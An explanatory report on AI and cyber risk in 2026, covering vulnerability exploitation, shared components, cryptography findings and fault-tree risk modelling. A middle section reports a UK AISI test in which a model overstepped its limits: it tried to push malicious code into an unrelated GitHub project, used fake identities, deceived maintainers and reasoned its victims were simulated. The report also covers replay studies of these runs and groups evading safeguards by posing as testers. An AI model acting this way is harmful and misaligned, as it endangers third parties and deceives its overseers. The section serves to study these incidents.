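- The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).
- Of 332 exploited flaws in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36 percent came under attack within a day of publication and another 27 percent within a week.
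- VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.
- Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a median of 242 days for 1,732 flaws on the government's list. For 45 percent of them, the gap was over a year.

The CrowdSec and Heaton figures differ partly because CrowdSec measures the time to the first attack its network detects, while Heaton measures the time to official confirmation, which may come much later. Attackers also return to old flaws. Organisations typically take about three months to patch flaws, which exposes them both to attackers who move within days and to those who look for systems that remain unpatched.

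### Flaws in shared components

Programmers build most software partly from components other people wrote, so a flaw in a popular component appears in many products at once. The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that records what happens inside Java programs. It treated certain text as an instruction to look something up. An attacker could type such text into a login box or chat window, and when the program recorded it, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

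Log4j's maintainers released a first patch quickly, but many organisations did not know they were using the software. It was often part of a product that was itself part of another, so customers had to wait for a fix from a supplier that might be waiting for its own supplier. CrowdSec's *The 2025 Crowd-Powered Vulnerability & Exploitation Report* found that attackers were still exploiting Log4j on a large scale years later because patching remained uneven.

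Shared flaws also make it more likely that many organizations are hit at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of a serious break-in on a given day. If their flaws are unrelated, about 10 hospitals are broken into on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 25. If they all depend on one component and an attacker can exploit it everywhere at once, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are broken into on the same day. The average is 10 a day in both cases, but a break-in at all 1,000 would leave no unaffected hospitals to take in patients, as there would be if only 10 were hit.

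Sharing software components also has an advantage. One fix can protect everyone who uses a component, and maintainers do not have to find and correct the same mistake in 1,000 separate programs.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and confirms who sent it, is among the most widely shared foundations of computing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. These lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

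The companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They also see no immediate threat to the public. According to Bloomingbit (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether the findings affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin's signatures use.

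On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if an attack would take a long time or exceptional resources. Someone could also record encrypted messages now and read them years later, which would matter more for state secrets than for most private messages. The Record (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

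Johnson (2026) concluded on 6 December that a collapse of cryptography does not appear imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to*). OpenAI and Anthropic still recommend moving faster to the new standards. They plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Fixing a mathematical weakness takes longer than an ordinary patch because it usually requires replacing the algorithm, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. A "post-quantum" algorithm isn't necessarily safe either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. The NIST standards have withstood more scrutiny, but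 the December statement rules out only the weaknesses the two companies found.

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, so a third party might find them too. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A thief who broke into either company could now learn about a flaw that affects much of the internet, even without stealing a model.

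### Society's systems and AI developers' systems

Software flaws at hospitals, banks and power companies determine what an attacker can damage, while flaws at an AI developer can give a thief access to model weights, training secrets or unpublished vulnerabilities.

Thousands of organisations may need to patch the same hospital software, while an AI developer can repair its own systems without waiting for anyone except its suppliers. However, the developer has less room for error, because a patch cannot recover model weights that someone has already copied. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the scale of one company's repairs, but the total does not show how many of those issues a thief could have used to steal weights.

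AI developers run many of the same software components as everyone else. A single flaw like Log4Shell could therefore both make it easier to steal a capable model and leave other organisations open to attacks that use the model.

### What the 2026 counts measure

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) takes the figure from VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of the vulnerabilities with the help of AI. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

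According to VulnCheck figures in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), about 1.4 percent of the software flaws published in 2026 are known to have been exploited. That share has barely changed, but the total is now much larger. VulnCheck's catalogue lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, whereas 1.4 percent of the 2025 total would be about 670. The 2026 share may also rise, since attackers often exploit flaws long after publication.

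Other counts of exploited flaws are much lower. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The website Zero Day Clock, which combines several public catalogues, counted 674 for the same eight months.

| Counted by | Period in 2026 | Published flaws | Exploited flaws | Basis of the exploited count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November | Over 100,000 | 1,363 | Entries in VulnCheck's own catalogue |
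| Zero Day Clock | January to August | 57,883 | 674 | First listing in any of several catalogues |
| Google | January to August | 5,045 in January, rising to 10,740 in August | 141 | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period |

Zero Day Clock advises against dividing one count by the other. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws even if the software hasn't changed. This is a good reason to treat the 1.4 percent as a rough guide.

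A larger count of recorded vulnerabilities can also reflect better detection. The flaws were already in the software, often for years, and anyone could have found them. If researchers find twice as many and maintainers and users fix them promptly, the count rises even though the software becomes safer. Publication increases the danger when it alerts attackers to flaws that most users have not yet patched, but the total shows neither effect.

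Microsoft's figures need similar care. Krebs on Security (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credits language models for the volume. Customers who installed the fixes became safer. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that a single update can now contain up to 1,000 fixes, and that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with severe effects.

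Anthropic's figures give more detail on the delay between finding software flaws and fixing them. In its Project Glasswing, selected defenders use Claude Mythos models to search important software for flaws. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent of those checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

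Anthropic's public ledger then listed 7,349 findings. According to VulnCheck's analysis, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn entries were removed. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and not yet reported 193.

Anthropic's ledger probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVE entries, twice the number marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. By 30 November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, leaving about seven in eight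 without a confirmed patch. Some of the increase in confirmed patches may reflect late recording, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches.

Human review is the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that the 94.2 percent rate may not hold for unchecked reports. False reports take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws. Curl now handles less serious reports in public so that more people can help.

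### Will AI favour defenders?

There is a good case that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Developers can search their code for flaws before most attackers have access to it. Fixing a flaw removes it for every future user, and a program that nobody is changing has a limited number of flaws. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, similarly argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones first.

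Formal verification could go further than ordinary testing. Tests try a program on some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input within its scope. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step, so users don't have to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. Writing these proofs used to be slow. The proofs for one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs.

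A proof protects only against what its theorem rules out. For one of the libraries, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out an important type of flaw, but it doesn't prevent attacks that use a stolen password or a badly chosen permission. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that proofs are very sensitive to how people state the theorem, and experts often still have to check that statement. Organisations also have to install the verified version, which involves the same delay as any other patch.

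The immediate outlook is worse. In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies sell AI and security products, so they have an interest in the warning. They also said that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

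So far, AI seems to have helped researchers find flaws more than it has helped attackers exploit them. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported this conclusion from a VulnCheck researcher. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, although investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used it. Attacks with AI agents then rose during the autumn.

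Defenders' head start is also short. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that open-weight models trail the best models in cyber skills by four to seven months. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw on its first day, the maintainers take two months to patch it, and half the users still haven't installed the patch 87 days later. Those users are still exposed nearly five months after the flaw was found, about when attackers may be able to download a model that can find it too.

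Patching faster has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

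One outage is weak evidence about how often patches cause failures, and delaying a patch can do more harm than a brief interruption. But a faulty patch to a shared component can disable many organisations at once, just as an attack on it can. Installing a patch on a few machines first limits that danger but leaves the others exposed a little longer.

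## How do the number, skill and intentions of actors matter?

The EU Code includes the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors in its entry on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. AI can directly increase the number and capacity of these actors, but it affects their motivation less directly.

### Number, capacity and motivation

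An attacker's capacity includes skill, tools, money, staff and time. An AI model adds to it by writing code that the attacker could not have written, or by doing a week's work in an hour. RAND's five categories mostly rank attackers by capacity. Only the step from a leading state's standard operations to its top-priority ones clearly reflects how much the attacker wants to steal a model. The scale does not show how many attackers fall into each category.

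Greater capacity also means that more people can carry out an attack. If 10,000 people want to shut down a hospital's computers and one in 1,000 of them knows how, there are ten potential attackers. If an AI model raises that share to one in 100, there are 100 potential attackers, even though nobody has become more hostile. The newcomers may also be more willing to take risks. People who can break into computers unaided can often find well-paid lawful work, so they have more to lose than people who need a model's help.

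The number of attacks can grow faster than the number of attackers, because one person can set many AI agents to work on different targets at once.

An actor's motivation depends on money, politics, deterrence and the chance of being caught. Even if AI doesn't change what people want, it can change which crimes are profitable. Suppose a gang spends $3,000 worth of work on each company it tries to blackmail, and one company in ten pays $20,000. The gang earns an average of $2,000 per attempt, a loss of $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the gang makes an average profit of $1,500 per attempt, which gives it a reason to commit a crime it had previously avoided. Hijacked AI accounts can also make criminals less afraid of arrest by hiding who is behind an attack. Deterrence between states probably changes less. A government that could disable a rival's power grid but fears retaliation would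 still fear it if the attack became cheaper, unless it expected to hide its role.

The Code's entry covers only attackers, but the number and capacity of defenders also matter. A model that creates more attackers can still reduce total harm if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

### Why have some feared attacks been rare?

Security experts have warned for decades of attacks that would black out a country or start an epidemic, yet such attacks have been rare. Perhaps few people want to carry them out, or willing people lack the skill, or people with both the will and the skill lack an opportunity. The explanation matters because a model can give people skills much more easily than it can make them want to kill.

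| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Likely effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of intent | Capable groups leave exposed targets alone; police and AI companies find few attempts | Small, unless attacks become more profitable or harder to trace |
| Lack of skill | Many attempts fail; in controlled trials, beginners succeed with AI and fail without it | Large |
| Lack of opportunity | Attackers test a system's defences and give up; attacks follow quickly when a new flaw appears | Depends on whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first |

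The history of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo suggests that a lack of skill can be the obstacle to an attack. The sect had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway instead.

Lack of opportunity is probably not the main limit on ordinary cyberattacks. Organisations typically leave known flaws open for about three months, yet attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4 percent of the flaws published in 2026. This low share does not prove that willing attackers are scarce, because many of the other flaws are of little use to them, but attackers are very unlikely to have run out of targets. Power stations and banks may be better protected than the average organisation, so opportunity could still be the main limit on attacks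 against them.

A low number of successful attacks is consistent with all three explanations, so counting them cannot show which is correct. Data on failed attempts would reveal more, but intelligence agencies keep many foiled plots secret, and an AI company sees only the requests to its own models. A sudden change in one factor is more informative. If attacks increase soon after powerful AI tools become cheap, while victims' defences stay much the same, then a shortage of skill or labour was probably holding attackers back.

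### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Something similar happened in autumn 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

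Figures from Japan suggest that the rise may have been steep. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest. Sixteen days is also a short period, and a single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports.

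The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the view that willing attackers had lacked skill or labour. The weaknesses they used were familiar, and it is unlikely that many more people began wanting to attack companies within a few weeks. However, lower costs may have made some crimes profitable, so the rise in attacks does not separate the effect of capacity from that of motivation. It is also unclear whether new attackers appeared or existing ones did more. To find out, investigators would have to trace a large sample of the attacks to particular groups.

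The finding about good practice is only partly reassuring. A new kind of attack is more likely to go unnoticed and so be missing from the NCSC's evidence. Many organisations also do not follow good practice, as their slow patching shows.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded an attack with no hostile person behind it. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which seven AI models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's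 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data. After permitted methods failed, it found that a machine in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It planned to put malicious code into a GitHub project so that the machine might download it. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. Attacking a target through software it gets from someone else is called a supply-chain attack.

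Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then opened a GitHub account through services that hid its origin, submitted the code and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer tested other code that the model had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model then created a second false identity to vouch for its submission. It told a reviewer that the problem was an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The maintainers never accepted the code. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

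UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The testers' own choices contributed to the attack. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because a model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations, and told Scientific American that nobody should run tests without it.

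Anthropic has found four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe, though only 9.2 million of the records showed enough signs of internet access for a closer check. The search suggests that such attacks are rare, but does not show how often they happen when models have the opportunity.

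### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 often described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. Anthropic and UK AISI therefore replayed the run in a simulated environment, where the model could not do damage, and changed what it had read or written earlier.

Editing the record of the model's run seems to have more effect before an attack begins than after. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The share fell to 13 percent when the company added a remark about possible harm to real people to the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting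 malicious code to an open-source project* that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply that somebody has approved its course.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, for UK AISI, 2026) describes replays that started just before the model submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary that the model used to continue its long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5, when questioned separately, usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked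 in three of 25 replays.

An explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, while information about the victim stopped none. Anthropic's early edits may have worked better because the model had not yet started. But Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning rather than its summary, so timing may not be the only cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it came from a drive to complete the task, though they lack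 the training data to confirm this.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why some made no attempt.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
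| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

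Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Researchers who study human attackers also struggle to tell such reasons apart, because they can seldom read the attackers' private reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's written reasoning may not reveal the true cause of its behaviour.

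The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because these models mentioned that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet than its score suggests.

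### Threat actor or hazard?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent and entity. Intent separates deliberate misuse from accidents. Entity identifies whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination, with many degrees of autonomy in between. For example, an attack with a biological weapon made with AI help is intentional and comes from humans.

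The July attack is harder to classify. The entity was mainly the AI, though people supplied the task and the internet connection. No person meant to harm the maintainers, but the model planned its deception. The first draft of the EU Code, a European Commission text, refers to "unintentional (including misalignment) risks", which suggests that intent means human intent. By that usage, the attack was unintentional even though the model planned it.

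Chin treats models' capabilities as hazards because they can serve good or bad ends, so Mythos 5's hacking skill is a hazard no matter who directs it. Chin also avoids the term "threat modelling" for AI risks in general, because it implies a threat actor and some of these risks don't involve one.

Mythos 5 can reasonably count as both an actor and a hazard. It reacted to the maintainers, editing its earlier activity to look harmless and considering a new identity. Because it can adapt to precautions, unlike a hazard such as faulty wiring, defenders need to plan for what such a model might try next, as they would with a human attacker. For the developer and the testers, the model is a hazard that they can retrain, disconnect or switch off. Treating it only as an actor could distract from their responsibility, and UK AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the attack.

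The classification affects which precautions are useful. Against intentional misuse, Chin lists checks on customers, disruption of malicious use and stronger security. Customer checks would not have helped in July, because the customer was a trusted government tester. They can also fail against people, and Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that four hacking groups got around models' safeguards, often by presenting their work as authorised security testing. Careful review of outside code, by contrast, protects a project whether the sender is a criminal or a model.

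An assessor who looks only for "malicious actors" in the Code's offence-defence entry would miss Mythos 5, which fits better under the Code's propensities. Counting potential actors also works differently for AI, because copies of a model share the same training and any harmful tendency that came from it, whereas one criminal's motives reveal little about another's. Copies can also help each other. During the UK AISI test, one agent left public messages explaining how to use its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Shared training does not make every copy act alike, however, since Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of 43 runs.

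## How do sources combine into a larger risk?

Model theft, software flaws and hostile actors can combine in five main ways. A harm may need all of them, or any one of several may be enough. One source may multiply the effect of another, a single condition may cause several sources at once, or the sources may strengthen each other in a feedback loop.

### Five patterns

A group that wants to shut down a country's hospitals with a stolen model needs the model and a software flaw that many hospitals share. If the group, the model or the flaw is missing, this particular attack cannot happen. Engineers call this an AND combination, and it favours defenders because they need to remove only one of the three.

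An attacker can obtain a capable model by stealing weights, distilling a model's abilities, hijacking someone's account or downloading an open-weight model. These routes form an OR combination, meaning that any one of them is enough. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being open, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is, and closing one route lowers this only to 27 percent. The routes are not fully interchangeable, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights pose similar risks to open weights but may lack any measures against misuse, and thieves do not share developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons for caution.

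Criminals attacked hospitals long before capable AI existed, so such attacks don't require AI, but AI can multiply the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk using factors such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the cost of a successful attack. Suppose 100 criminals make ten attempts each per year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles all four factors, the damage rises sixteenfold to $160 million. Removing the AI would prevent $150 million of that damage but not the original $10 million.

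A common cause makes several sources more likely at the same time. For example, a flaw like Log4Shell could expose both an AI developer and the hospitals a model thief might attack. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) review AI security in critical infrastructure. They warn of "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations" when an attacker compromises the AI supply chain, which runs from training data to software updates. Two power companies with different owners, staff and servers could still install the same corrupted update.

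Software flaws and model theft can form a feedback loop, in which flaws let a thief steal a model, the thief uses the model to find more flaws, and those flaws make the next theft easier. There is better evidence that models can find flaws than that thieves have stolen models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that the most advanced models are particularly good at finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, although they cannot yet complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently does not count the leaks that RAND cited.

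### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to work out how several events lead to a failure. Engineers at Bell Labs developed the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile (Ruijters and Stoelinga, *Fault Tree Analysis*). A 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use it on a large scale. The US nuclear regulator then began teaching the method to its staff, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues turned the course material into a standard reference, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981).

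An analyst puts the harm at the top of the tree and works backwards to its causes, which meet at gates. At an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. At an OR gate, one is enough. For independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

- AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula works out the chance that none of the events occurs and subtracts it from 1.

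A tree for the hospital attack could have an AND gate at the top with three inputs: a shared flaw, a willing and able group, and access to a capable model. Below "access", an OR gate would have two inputs, stealing the model or using an equally capable open-weight one.

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The hospital tree has two such sets. Both contain the flaw and the group; one also contains theft, and the other the open-weight model. Every event in them is a risk source in the sense of ISO 31000 and the EU Code. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which applies a formal theory of causation, similarly finds that each member of a minimal cut set is a cause, although the set as a whole is not.

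Minimal path sets are more useful for choosing safeguards. A path set is a group of events whose absence guarantees that the harm does not occur. The hospital tree has three minimal path sets: the flaw, the group, and theft together with the open-weight model. Preventing theft alone therefore does not guarantee that the harm is avoided.

Both formulas give wrong answers when events share a cause. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, which has a probability of 10 percent. Multiplying the inputs' probabilities gives 1 percent, but the correct answer is 10 percent. A developer could make a similar mistake about two layers of security around its weights. If each layer independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, both fail 1 percent of the time. A 5 percent chance of a flaw in shared software that makes both layers fail would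 raise this to about 6 percent. Analysts can add the shared flaw to the tree as a separate event, but they have to identify it themselves, because no automated method can find it from the tree alone.

### Event trees, pathways and Bayesian networks

An event tree runs forwards, from a starting event to its possible outcomes. After a theft of weights, for example, an analyst could ask in turn whether the thief has enough computing power, whether the model finds a flaw that hospitals have not patched, and whether the hospitals notice the intrusion in time. Each possible answer opens a new branch. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the answers that lead to it, each estimated given the answers before it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes the bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree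 for an event's causes to an event tree for its consequences and marks the barriers on both sides.

Analysts can also trace a pathway without assigning probabilities, as Chin does for cyber offence. The hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities, the event is an attack by someone who misuses it, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and international conflict. The pathway shows where safeguards could go. Developers can limit the model's capabilities at the start, defenders can strengthen their systems in the middle, and governments and companies can limit the damage at the end.

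Chin acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario and does not estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. Chin also classifies cyber offence as a linear risk, meaning that causes lead to effects in a chain. This classification suits a single attack but not the feedback loop between model theft and software vulnerabilities, since Chin counts feedback loops as a feature of non-linear risks.

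Bayesian networks can show dependencies that a simple fault tree leaves out. They link events or conditions with arrows, and each arrow means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each event has a table of its probabilities under every combination of the conditions that affect it. Touzet and colleagues suggest a network in which the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. Analysts can convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network and then relax its strict logic, so that an attack follows in, say, only 70 percent of cases where all the necessary sources are present.

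The extra detail makes these networks hard to fill in. An event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Even the number of pairwise links grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found that most current AI risk models assume the factors are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

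The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a circle, so the network cannot directly represent a feedback loop. One solution is to draw a separate copy of the network for each month. A theft in January can then make new flaws more likely in February, which can make another theft more likely in March.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these dependencies matter. Suppose in a given year there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals a capable model, a 50 percent chance that a widespread software flaw exists, and a 20 percent chance that a group is willing and able to use both. Suppose also that an attack occurs whenever all three are present.

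| Assumptions | Calculation | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The three sources are independent | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1% |
| Theft has an 18% chance with the flaw and 2% without it | 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.2 | 1.8% |
| The group is also present in 60% of cases where theft and the flaw coincide | 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.6 | 5.4% |
| The three sources are independent, but there is also a 30% chance of an equally capable open-weight model | (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) × 0.5 × 0.2 | 3.7% |
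| The same, but defenders prevent all theft | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 3% |

The risk rises from 1 to 5.4 percent although the chance of each source stays the same. Imagine 1,000 such years. The flaw exists in 500 of them. Theft occurs in 90 of those years and in 10 of the other 500, so its chance is still 10 percent. But theft and the flaw now coincide in 90 years, compared with 50 if they were independent. The group is present in 54 of these 90 years, which gives the 5.4 percent risk, and in 146 of the other 910, so it still appears in 20 percent of all years.

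Such links are plausible, since a thief may get in through the same flaw that exposes the hospitals, and a group that plans an attack may steal the model for that purpose. If analysts know only the three separate chances, the combined risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. The upper limit is the chance of theft, because every attack requires one.

Because a group could use the open-weight model instead of a stolen one, stopping every theft would lower the risk by less than a fifth, from 3.7 to 3 percent. Halving either the chance of a widespread flaw or the chance that a willing and able group exists would halve the risk, to 1.85 percent, because both cut sets include the flaw and the group.

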